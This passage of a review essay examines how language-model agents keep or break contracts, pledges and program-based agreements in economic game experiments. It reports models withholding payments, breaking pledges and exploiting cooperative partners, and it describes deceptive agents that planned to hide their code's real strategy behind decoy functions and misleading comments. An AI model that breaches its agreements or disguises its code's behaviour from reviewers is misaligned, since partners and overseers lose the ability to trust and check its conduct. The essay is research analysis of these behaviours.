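where *R* is its payoff when both comply, *T* its highest payoff from a breach, and *P* its payoff when neither side performs. For the customer in the example, these are 370, 376 and 200, so a 3.4% chance of another contract is enough to make it pay the last 6 dollars. The caterer gets 60 by performing, 106 by leaving in week 4 and 0 without a deal, so it needs a chance of at least 43%.

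Not every model responds to such odds. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini began defecting unconditionally when the chance of the game ending after each round rose to 75%, but OpenAI's model remained cooperative. The instruction in ContractSim was also untrue, since no further contract followed. An operator could honestly give that instruction only if it expected to deal with the same partner again.

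Compliance cost the models money. With both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards the reference customer's, so they mostly gave up what they had been withholding. Gemini still earned more than the reference customer, but only because it continued to breach. Caterers earned much less than the reference caterer, perhaps because they bought too many ingredients to be safe. An operator that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave these instructions out.

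### Untrustworthy or obedient

The original prompt gave customers the priority of "maximizing your private utility", listed 0 dollars among the permitted payments, and did not describe the contract as binding. A customer that kept the last payment was doing what its operator had asked. The sharp drop after one added instruction supports the view that the models were mostly following instructions.

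Obedience to instructions does not fully explain the models' behaviour. GPT's results show that the customer could gain by withholding money under at least nine contracts in ten, yet Claude, given the same instruction, withheld it in only about a quarter of games. The caterers also kept to their contracts more than a pure profit-maximiser would have, though some may have overlooked the gain from leaving early. The models seem to give some weight to the contract itself, and the amount seems to vary between them.

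That weight may depend on the setting. Sajja and colleagues repeated one highly uncertain environment with the caterer recast as a hotel cleaner or a supplier of AI computing services, and multiplied all amounts of money by 100 or 1,000. Averaged over both roles and all three reference partners, Claude's breach rate rose from 32% in catering to 44% in cleaning and 57% in computing, while Gemini's stayed between 23% and 27%. They call the results qualitatively consistent, but the game was the same in every setting, so the story or the larger sums must have affected Claude.

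Sajja and colleagues did not try the obvious test of removing the instruction to maximise utility. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tried it in a related game. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises the product's value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer then names a price. Once the seller has spent the money, it does better to accept almost any offer than to refuse, so a seller that foresees a low offer does not adapt the product.

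In one treatment, the buyer and seller first sign a contract that gives the buyer the option to purchase at 15 but also lets the buyer ignore the option and make its own offer. In theory, this protects the seller no better than no contract. Among people, however, it raised the share of pairs in which the seller invested from 41.5% to 67.2%. In the main games between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no seller invested with or without this contract, and removing the instruction to maximise profit changed almost nothing. When the contract ruled out any other price, every seller invested.

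The result suggests that models acting for a business pursue profit without being told to. It is only indirect evidence about ContractSim, because a buyer that offers a low price there breaks no promise. Still, it suggests that a contract open to renegotiation may protect language agents less than it protects people.

Another limitation of ContractSim is that its prompt told each model it had negotiated the contract when it had not. Vanberg's participants treated their own promises differently from other people's, so models might keep contracts more often if they had negotiated them in their own context. The choice between the two readings matters less to a trading partner than to a developer, because the partner cannot see the prompt and many operators will ask their agents to make money.

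### When breach is efficient, and why an agent might follow through anyway

Some breaches leave both sides better off. Economists and lawyers call these *efficient breaches*. Suppose that in the last delivery week of the hardest environment, the caterer is one tomato short and tomatoes cost 3 dollars each. Half of an order may go missing, so the caterer has to order two to be sure of getting one. It would spend 6 dollars on a soup worth 3 dollars to the customer. Both would gain if the caterer left out the soup and paid the customer, say, 4 dollars.

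Withholding the last payment is never efficient in this sense, because the customer gains exactly what the caterer loses. Skipping a delivery in the example contract saves the caterer about 24 dollars of ingredients and deprives the customer of dishes worth 70 dollars. Efficient breach therefore excuses none of the customers' breaches and probably few of the caterers'. It also requires compensation, which ContractSim allows only through a payment-deduction clause. *Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod, 2010) limits legal persons to individuals, firms and government agencies. Under that definition, the agent itself could not owe damages outside the simulation, so the claim would be against its principal.

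A resolute agent chooses a plan and carries it out, even if it would gain by departing from the plan later. Keeping a contract can be rational for such an agent even without a penalty or future dealings, because partners would otherwise refuse to sign. Sajja and colleagues take the idea of resolute choice from the philosopher Edward McClennen. They prove that complying is a resolute agent's best plan if both sides gain from the contract, the victim of a breach ends up worse off than without a contract, and the partner knows the agent's plan before signing. If the partner might cheat too, the best plan is to comply conditionally.

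The second condition limits the argument, as Sajja and colleagues acknowledge. If the caterer in the example contract planned to leave in week 4, the customer would end up with 140 dollars instead of the 200 it started with, so an informed customer would not sign. But if the customer planned to keep the last 6 dollars, the caterer would still make a profit of about 54 dollars. The caterer would sign anyway, so the customer has no reason to change its plan. The argument therefore can't always rule out the breach that GPT committed most often, because the amount withheld can be too small, although even a slim prospect of another contract would deter it.

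The third condition is also hard to meet. Sajja and colleagues suggest that a partner could learn an agent's plan by studying its past conduct or by simulating the agent. Either method works only if the agent still runs on the same model with the same prompt. In their experiment, adding one instruction changed how often the models kept their contracts.

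## Language models under enforced contracts and mediators

GPT-5.6 Sol could withhold the caterer's last payment because nothing in ContractSim made it pay. If software carries out the contract, an agent's honesty matters much less. The agents still have to propose suitable terms, agree on them and notice what the terms leave out, and language models often make mistakes in these steps.

### Payment contracts in reinforcement learning

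The idea came to language models from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a transfer of reward that depends on what the agents do. If all the others accept, software adds the transfers to everyone's rewards. No agent can break such a contract, since an agent that takes the wrong action collects less reward.

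One of their test games was Cleanup, which resembles the game of apples and pollution that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used. Agents earn a point for each apple but nothing for cleaning the river, so selfish learners leave it dirty and the apples stop growing. Under the contract, the other agents give a cleaner up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removes.

Earlier researchers had let agents give each other reward whenever they liked. Such gifts don't help selfish agents, because once the river is clean, nobody gains by rewarding the agent that cleaned it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could only give gifts ended up defecting, while agents with contracts reached full cooperation in groups of two, four and eight.

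In larger versions of Cleanup, standard training fell short, probably because agents had to learn what to propose before they knew how everyone would behave under each contract. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under random contracts and then let them learn which contracts to propose. In almost all of the complex games, the agents then did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise the total reward.

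Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. This is stronger than the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues, which leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium. The difference arises because a single agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its partner accepts anything better than no contract, so the proposer chooses the most valuable arrangement and keeps the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the proposer could offer a contract that penalises defection and charges its partner a signing fee of just under 2. Both would then cooperate, but the proposer would get almost 5 and its partner barely more than 1. The guarantee no longer holds if more than one agent can propose.

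These agents chose only a number, such as the price of removing a piece of waste, and the researchers wrote the rest of the contract. Language models can also write the terms themselves. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) tried this in the video game Minecraft, in experiments they describe as preliminary. In one, an agent called Gizmo could earn 48 emeralds by mining all the iron, and another called Glitch could earn 30 by mining all the diamonds. Gizmo proposed that they divide the mining this way and that it pay Glitch 10 emeralds, which would have left Gizmo with 38 and Glitch with 40.

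Glitch forgot to subtract the payment and objected that Gizmo would have 48. After proposals of 14 and 9, they settled on 11, which was further from an equal split than Gizmo's first offer. The mistake affected only how much each agent got. Under the contract, each ore still went to the agent that valued it more, which the agents had failed to achieve without a contract.

### Six models and five devices

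Tewolde and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare several devices using the same language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four social dilemmas in every combination, including against copies of themselves, with three runs of each. In the prompts, the researchers told the models to maximise their own points and replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels.

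| Game | Choice | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 |
| Public Goods, three players | Give 1 point or keep it; gifts grow by half and everyone shares them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Name a price from 2 to 5; if prices differ, the lower bidder gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2 | 2 | 5 |
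| Trust Game | One player decides whether to invest more, the other whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |

When the game included a mediator or a contract, each agent first wrote a proposal. A mediator proposal stated which action the mediator would take for each number of players who delegated to it, and a contract proposal attached a payment to each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, they played the game with the winning proposal. They could still choose not to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if all of them signed it.

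Under repetition, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners each round and saw a record of what those partners had recently done. An extended version of the record also covered the partners' earlier partners.

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0% is what players get when all defect and 100% is what they get when all cooperate. Applying the same scale to the average payoffs in each game gives the following shares of the gain from cooperation.

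| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, extended record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a device, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, and they hardly ever mentioned trust or the other players' welfare in their explanations. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. As in ContractSim, the prompt asked for points, so this baseline shows only what the models do for a selfish operator.

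Contracts beat mediators by ten percentage points on average, but nearly all of that gap comes from the Public Goods game. In the other three games, the two performed about equally, and repetition did better than either in the Trust Game.

The Public Goods game is hard for a mediator because it has three players. If the mediator contributes for two players while the third keeps its point, the third gets 2 points, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. A sound mediator must therefore contribute only if all three delegate, which means any one player can block mediated cooperation by not delegating. A contract also needs all three signatures, but the models signed contracts more readily than they delegated.

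Reputation did worst of the five. In the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. The extended record, which theory favours, reduced cooperation. The models received the record as a list of matches nested within matches, which they may have been unable to use.

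Contracts were the least helpful device in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues added as a check. Players earn 5 each if both hunt stag. They averaged 3.67 without a device, 4.33 with contracts, and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other devices. GPT-4o and Qwen earned only 3.53 each with contracts. A player whose partner hunts stag doesn't gain by doing otherwise, so a contract has little incentive to correct, and the extra steps apparently confused the weaker models.

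### Selecting for models that earn more

Operators who care about points would gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this, starting with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1*f*), where *f* is its average payoff against the current mix, then rescaled the shares to total 100%. If one model earns 1 point more than another at every step, the ratio of its share to the other's grows about 150-fold in 50 steps.

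After this selection, groups achieved 99% of the gain from cooperation under repetition, and practically all of it with mediators and contracts. Without a device, the figure fell from 7% to 2%. (Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, where partners keep changing.)

A simple Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the result goes in opposite directions. Suppose a share *x* of the population is willing to cooperate and the rest always defect. Without a device, cooperators earn 2*x* on average and defectors earn 1 + 2*x*, so the cooperators disappear. Now add a mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate. Players that delegate earn 1 + *x* on average, while defectors earn 1 whomever they meet. Delegating therefore earns more than defecting as soon as anyone else delegates, and the advantage grows as delegation spreads.

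No model learned in this simulation. GPT-4o, for example, played as badly as before, but its share shrank. The result means that some of the six models cooperated well with each other and that the rest could not exploit them. Tewolde and colleagues take the result as a sign that the devices are robust against strong models. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but a real market would also attract agents built to exploit a particular device.

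Selection also removed some models that did well at first. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if everyone had defected. Since contract payments only move points between players, Qwen's surplus must have come from its partners. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average varied widely between runs, so a few very bad deals may account for most of its loss. As the mix of models changed, Qwen lost its advantage and finished second to last.

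### Sound proposals and models that refused them

A mediator proposal is sound if no player gains by staying out when all the others delegate. About 80% to 89% of proposals passed this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. The rate was about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, as did Qwen's in the Traveler's Dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the Public Goods game.

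A proposed mediator can fail if it plays the same action whether one player delegates or both do, as one in the sample prompts does. If that action is cooperation, delegating means cooperating unconditionally, and the other player does better by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues applied a stricter test to contracts. A proposal passed only if it made cooperating at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did. The pass rate was 94% in the Public Goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Trust Game was harder because its two players have different roles, but the contract must attach the same payment to an action whoever takes it. In that game, 83% of Claude's proposals passed, compared with between 50% and 67% for the other models.

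In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all players then usually signed the winning contract. Because a group needed only one sound proposal, the vote let it benefit from its most competent member.

Mediators left more room for error after the vote. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, even when it was a good one. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Choosing at random only loses points here, though it can make sense in a game like rock-paper-scissors. With mediators, GPT-4o captured 24% of the gain from cooperation, compared with 86% for Claude and 85% and 87% for the two Gemini versions.

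### Pledges on a coloured board

CoopEval's agents filled in short forms and never talked to each other. In CT-Bench, a board game by Wyse and colleagues, agents negotiate in ordinary language. The board is four by four, and moving onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that follows it using only its own chips has 10 left and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70.

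There are 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help.

Without a contract, players rely on pledges to pay for each other's later moves. A player loses 5 points by keeping a pledge and gains nothing in return once it no longer needs its partner, like the customer in ContractSim who has already received the last delivery. The prompt calls each player "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score".

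Wyse and colleagues compared this arrangement with three types of contract, all of which players negotiate before the first move:

- In the *code-like* contract, a judge model turns the conversation into a list of squares and who pays for each. Both players must approve the list, and software then transfers the chips.
- In the *natural-language* contract, there is no list. Whenever a player tries to move, the judge rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that square.
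- In the *point-sharing* contract, each player agrees to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal. Pledges to pay for moves remain voluntary.

The table covers games between two copies of the same model. Its last four columns give the percentage of games, across all 80 boards, in which both players finished.

| Model | Pledges not kept, no contract | No contract | Point-sharing | Natural-language | Code-like |
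|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 99% | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 46% | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 49% | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 70% | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 28% | 29% | 68% |
| Average | | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |

How often both players finished did not depend only on whether they kept their pledges. GPT-4.1 kept more than three quarters of its pledges, but both players finished in only 43% of its games. Scout kept fewer than half of its pledges, and both players finished in 71% of its games. A pair that makes few deals can fail even if both players keep their pledges.

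Almost all of the improvement from the code-like contract came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, while the other three models changed little. The contract helped because players needed fewer voluntary pledges, and they made 38% fewer than without a contract. They still failed to keep 29% of their pledges on average, only slightly below the 32% without a contract.

Point-sharing reduced unkept pledges only to 30%, though it should have made pledges easier to keep. Suppose each player promises its partner 10 points, to be transferred if the promiser finishes. The transfers cancel if both finish, but each player gains 10 points by giving up 5 for the chip that gets its partner to the goal. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that agreements to transfer rewards are easier to specify and enforce than agreements that prescribe actions. For these models, prescribing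 actions worked better, perhaps because it left them fewer decisions to get right.

### When a contract protects one side from the other

Games between different models show more clearly who benefits from a contract. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each player needs the other. The table gives average scores with no contract and with the code-like contract.

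| First player and score | Second player and score | Scores with the code-like contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: 69.5 | Haiku: 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku: 63.0 | GPT-4.1: 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1: 0 | Qwen-3-30B: 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B: 51.5 | GPT-4.1: 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Haiku kept all 81 of the pledges it had to act on, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109 and scored 7 to 9 points more than Haiku. The contract removed this advantage, but almost entirely by lowering GPT-4.1's score by about 10 points, and the combined score fell. With a partner like Haiku, GPT-4.1 would do better to decline the contract if it cared only about its own score.

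The contract helped far more against Qwen. When Qwen moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached the goal and then stopped helping. It kept 6 of 102 pledges. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen mostly turned down its offers, and neither player got far. Both players usually finished under the code-like contract.

Players can get some of this protection without a contract by swapping chips on the spot, so that neither has to rely on a later payment. In a version of the game that allowed this, players earned 93% of the best possible combined score without a contract on the boards where each needs the other. Point-sharing raised this to 95%, and the natural-language contract lowered it to 64%. Contracts in CT-Bench are therefore valuable in large part because one player has to help before the other does.

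### Why the natural-language contract did worse

On the boards where each player needs the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract. This rose to 79% with the code-like contract but fell to 46% with the natural-language contract, which the judge enforced.

Contracts in both formats covered around 2.6 squares per game. The two players together need four chips from each other, so the average contract left a gap that they had to fill with further arrangements. They accepted 1.4 of these per game under the code-like contract and 0.7 under the natural-language one.

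Wyse and colleagues examined the reasons models gave for declining to arrange more help. The models said the existing contract made it unnecessary in 94% of cases under the natural-language format and 74% under the code-like one. They seem to have treated a friendly conversation that ended in agreement as a complete solution. The code-like format's list of squares makes it easier to see that one is missing.

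The judge's errors were probably not the cause. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves it had allowed under natural-language contracts and found three mistakes, in each of which the judge confused a square with a nearby one. This check can't reveal moves that the judge wrongly refused, which would be more likely to strand a player. But if refusals had been frequent, players should have crossed fewer squares under the contract, and they crossed about the same number in both formats.

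The formats also differ in more than wording, because players had to read and approve the code-like list before it took effect, whereas the natural-language agreement applied as soon as they said they agreed. A fairer test would have players approve a plain-English summary that names each square. If that closed most of the gap, the approval step would matter more than the code-like format.

The effect also varied between models. The natural-language contract helped GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-235B, which had often failed without a contract, and hurt Haiku and Maverick, which had usually succeeded without one. All six models date from 2025. Wyse and colleagues ran every model except GPT-4.1 once per board with each contract type. When they ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, its natural-language results changed by 10 percentage points, but the contract types ranked in the same order.

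### Who gains when one side is stronger

On the boards where only the blue player needs help, the code-like contract raised blue's average score by 68% and left red's about the same. This is odd because the players were prompted to be selfish, and red could have demanded a lot in return for its help.

The scoring explains why red gained so little. Suppose red can finish alone in six moves and score 70. If the players agree to pay for one square each, red saves a chip on its own route and spends one on blue's, so it still scores 70. Blue, which would otherwise get nothing, can score up to 70. An equal exchange of squares gives the whole benefit to the weaker player, and 49% of the code-like contracts on these boards were equal exchanges. To gain anything, red would have to ask blue to pay for more squares than red pays for.

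Point-sharing contracts were much less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player was to receive any points, compared with 74% for the two Qwen models. Points are easier to bargain over than squares because a player can ask for 15 instead of 10 without planning a new route. Players in red's position who presented a final offer gained an average of 7.4 points from the agreement.

Red, the stronger side, also negotiated a larger net gain when GPT-4.1 players could see each other's chips and best routes (12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not). Seeing each other's positions may help agents find a deal, but it also shows the stronger agent how much its partner depends on it.

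No format reliably made both players better off than they would have been alone. On these boards, both were better off in 0% of games without a contract, 6% with code-like contracts, 9% with natural-language contracts and 10% with point-sharing.

### Agreements that software cannot fully enforce

In both CoopEval and CT-Bench, software applies the agreed terms every time. Suppose instead that the software catches a defector with probability *q*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so the penalty must exceed 2/*q* to deter it. If half of all breaches go unnoticed, the penalty must exceed 4. An agent may not have that much to lose, particularly if its operator can shut it down and start another.

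Requiring a deposit is one way to make sure a penalty can be collected. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for testing language agents, includes a task in which both sides deposit 2 points and lose them if they break the agreement. With the payoffs above, a deposit of 2 would be slightly too small to deter defection even if the software caught every breach, because a defector would keep 5 − 2 = 3, the same as it gets by cooperating.

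The software must also be able to verify what each agent did. It can check that a chip changed hands or that an agent delivered a file, but usually not how carefully the agent worked. Suppose two agents build a program together, and careful work by either one takes 3 points from its own payoff but adds 2 points to each agent's payoff. If both are careful, each gains 4 − 3 = 1 point. But an agent that works carelessly keeps 3 points and gives up only 2, so both do careless work. A contract that pays on delivery doesn't change this, because an agent that delivers careless work is paid the same.

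Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study this problem in general. They consider situations that a contract must treat the same way even though the best action differs between them. They prove that if the best action is not an equilibrium in some of these situations, selfish agents lose some of the possible benefit under any contract. The proof is short because the condition already contains most of the conclusion. The result's practical importance depends on how often real contracts meet the condition, and contracts for work whose quality is hard to judge probably meet it often.

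Their remedy is to build agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times everyone's combined payoff. In the example, careful work lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the combined payoff by 1, so an agent with λ above 1 works carefully without any enforcement. In experiments with language models, Huang and colleagues found that such preferences added to what contracts achieved. They also acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit these agents unless partners can verify each other's preferences, which brings back the problem of trust that contracts were meant to avoid.

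A reliable judge is easier to find for CT-Bench than for most agreements, because the judge only had to decide whether a conversation covered a particular square. A clause that requires "reasonable effort" or "a report of good quality" has no fixed list of answers, and two competent judges could disagree about it. A party that could lose the decision also has a reason to word its claims to suit the judge, and the players in CT-Bench had little opportunity to do this.

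Finally, software that always carries out a contract's terms does so even when both parties would rather it didn't. In ContractSim, an automatic penalty for any missing dish would rule out efficient breaches, such as leaving out a soup that costs more to make than it is worth and compensating the customer, unless the contract provided for them. Neither CoopEval nor CT-Bench lets players renegotiate a contract once it is in force, so neither tests whether language models could repair a bad one.

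## Language models that submit readable code as their strategy

Outside software enforces contracts in CoopEval and CT-Bench. In an open-source game, each player's own program carries out the agreement, and the other player can rely on the agreement only if it can predict what that program will do. FairBot does this by searching for proofs. A language model can read almost any program, but it sometimes predicts the program's behavior incorrectly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how often models make this mistake, then had models write programs of their own.

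### Reading 239 programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. The model receives a strategy's code and has to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. They found the right answers by running each program. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices.

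A model might recognise a well-known strategy from its name, so in the masked version of the test, the researchers removed the comments and replaced strategy names with meaningless labels. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced function and variable names with random strings.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
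| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Names made little difference, so the models seem to follow the logic of the code. However, they may have seen these strategies in training and could recognise some by their structure. Reasoning before answering mattered much more, at least for the weaker models.

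All the models did worse on programs that make random choices, but some of these errors may come from chance rather than from misreading the code. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds about 60% of the time, so if the researchers ran it only once, the answer they counted as correct depended partly on luck.

### What a 12% error rate would cost

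Suppose two players each cooperate if their model predicts that the other's program will, and each model is wrong 12% of the time, whether the other program cooperates or defects. By the formulas for fallible readers given earlier, a player who keeps the agreement earns 2.87 on average instead of 3, and one whose program always defects earns 1.48. The agreement is therefore still worth keeping, though both players cooperate in only 77% of games. Larger groups do much worse. Five diners who read each other's programs make 20 readings, and the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%.

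The errors may also be mostly of one kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how many of the 239 strategies are cooperative. If 24% were uncooperative, a model could be right 88% of the time and still mistake half of the uncooperative ones for cooperators. A program that always defects would then earn 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 on average, as much as one that keeps the agreement.

An opponent with something to gain might write a program to fool a language model, though nobody wrote the strategies in the library for that purpose. If the opponent can run the same model privately, it can keep trying programs until one passes. If each program has a 12% chance of passing, this takes about eight attempts on average.

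The test also covers only part of what a partner needs to know. Tit for tat, a program that always cooperates, and a program that starts defecting in round 11 would all count as cooperative. A player deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how the other program will treat the player's own, which may behave nothing like an unconditional cooperator.

No SPARC scores appear to have been published for models newer than these, but current models would probably do better. The Claude models that Duclaux and colleagues used in 2026 wrote computer-checked proofs of how programs act against each other, which is much harder than answering yes or no.

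### Ten stages of rewriting

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A match had ten stages. In each stage, an agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python function, which then played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, the agent saw the opponent's last one and the history of play. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

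The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one coin of each colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

All agents were told to maximise their score. Some, called selfish here, had no other instructions. The cooperative agents were also told to avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. The deceptive agents were allowed to mislead, and were told that the opponent would later see their code.

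GPT-4o compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and labelled how the agent had responded. A program could have several labels.

| Response | Meaning | Most typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Defends against the opponent's last program | Cooperative agents |
| Imitation | Copies part of its logic | Cooperative agents |
| Exploitation attempt | Targets a weakness in it | Deceptive agents |
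| Feint | Mainly tries to mislead the opponent | Deceptive agents |

Selfish agents mixed countermeasures with exploitation attempts. Only 9.9% of responses after the first stage had no apparent link to the opponent's last program. GPT-4o also had access to the agents' private descriptions of their strategies, so a "feint" may reflect an agent's stated plan more than its code's behavior.

In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent wrote a program that differed greatly from its plan. The agent planned to hide a routine that looks one move ahead by adding a decoy function and comments describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it wrote has neither. It tries each possible move, predicts the opponent's reply and picks the move with the best result, so a careful reader would have seen what it was doing. It bases this prediction on the opponent's rule from the previous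 stage and never looks at the opponent's current code.

All three types earned most when their partner was cooperative. Deceptive and selfish agents exploited cooperative ones to what Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call a moderate degree, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Selfish agents were strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied between pairings. The paper charts these payoffs without giving the numbers, so it is hard to say how much cooperative agents lost.

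### Old code and current code

In the theory of open-source games, a program reads the program it is about to face. The programs in this experiment received the opponent's current code as an input, but they had only ordinary text-processing tools to interpret it. Kimi K2 could understand code much better, but it saw only the opponent's previous program, which the opponent could replace before the next stage.

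A submitted program was therefore binding for ten rounds. After that, it was only evidence of what its author tended to write. An agent that wrote a countermeasure to it was assuming that the opponent's next program would be similar.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced whether the opponent's current code affected each program's decisions. This was most common in the first stage and then dropped sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves, while in the Coin Game they became more complex. Programs may have used the opponent's code most in the first stage because the agents had no earlier play to respond to, and the prompt said that their programs could analyse that code.

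People have made a similar choice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random.

In a game with a known end, a program that ignores its opponent's code can be exploited. Against tit for tat, a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. A program that checked its opponent's code for a final defection could refuse to cooperate from the start. The agents' cooperation thus seems to have depended mostly on repetition, which doesn't require readable code.

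### Which goals survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population that started with equal shares of the three types. Types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over regardless of the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

They take this as a sign that cooperative goals can survive competition. That is fair for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same result shows that deceptive goals can survive too. They describe the end points as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compared only three prompts for a single model, and a fourth prompt might have beaten all three.

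### Whether models find conditional cooperation unaided

In a game played once, tit for tat has no history to respond to, so cooperation has to depend on the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closest to testing this when they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of these programs, written separately, cooperated on 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

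This idea came from the prompt, which explained it and suggested ways to carry it out, such as counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. An opponent could defeat that check by repeating "COOPERATE". The prompt also recommended tit for tat as a fallback, which alone may account for much of the cooperation. The programs never faced an opponent that tried to exploit them.

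In Lin and colleagues' method, each model writes its program against its partner's fixed code, which avoids the problem of outdated code. In the Climbing Game, one of their simple games, both players get 11 if both choose the first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. A player who can't see its partner's choice has good reason to play safe, yet the agents settled on the first action. Some of the programs the model wrote crashed, and in the food-collecting task the best pair came from the 16th update. Since neither player had a reason to cheat, these tasks tested coordination and not whether a model would make its cooperation conditional.

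*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 9,216 strategies for social dilemmas written by three recent models, but these strategies take the history of play as input rather than the other player's code. The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations did respond to each other's code, but people had designed them. Whether a language model would write something like FairBot without being told about it seems to be an open question.

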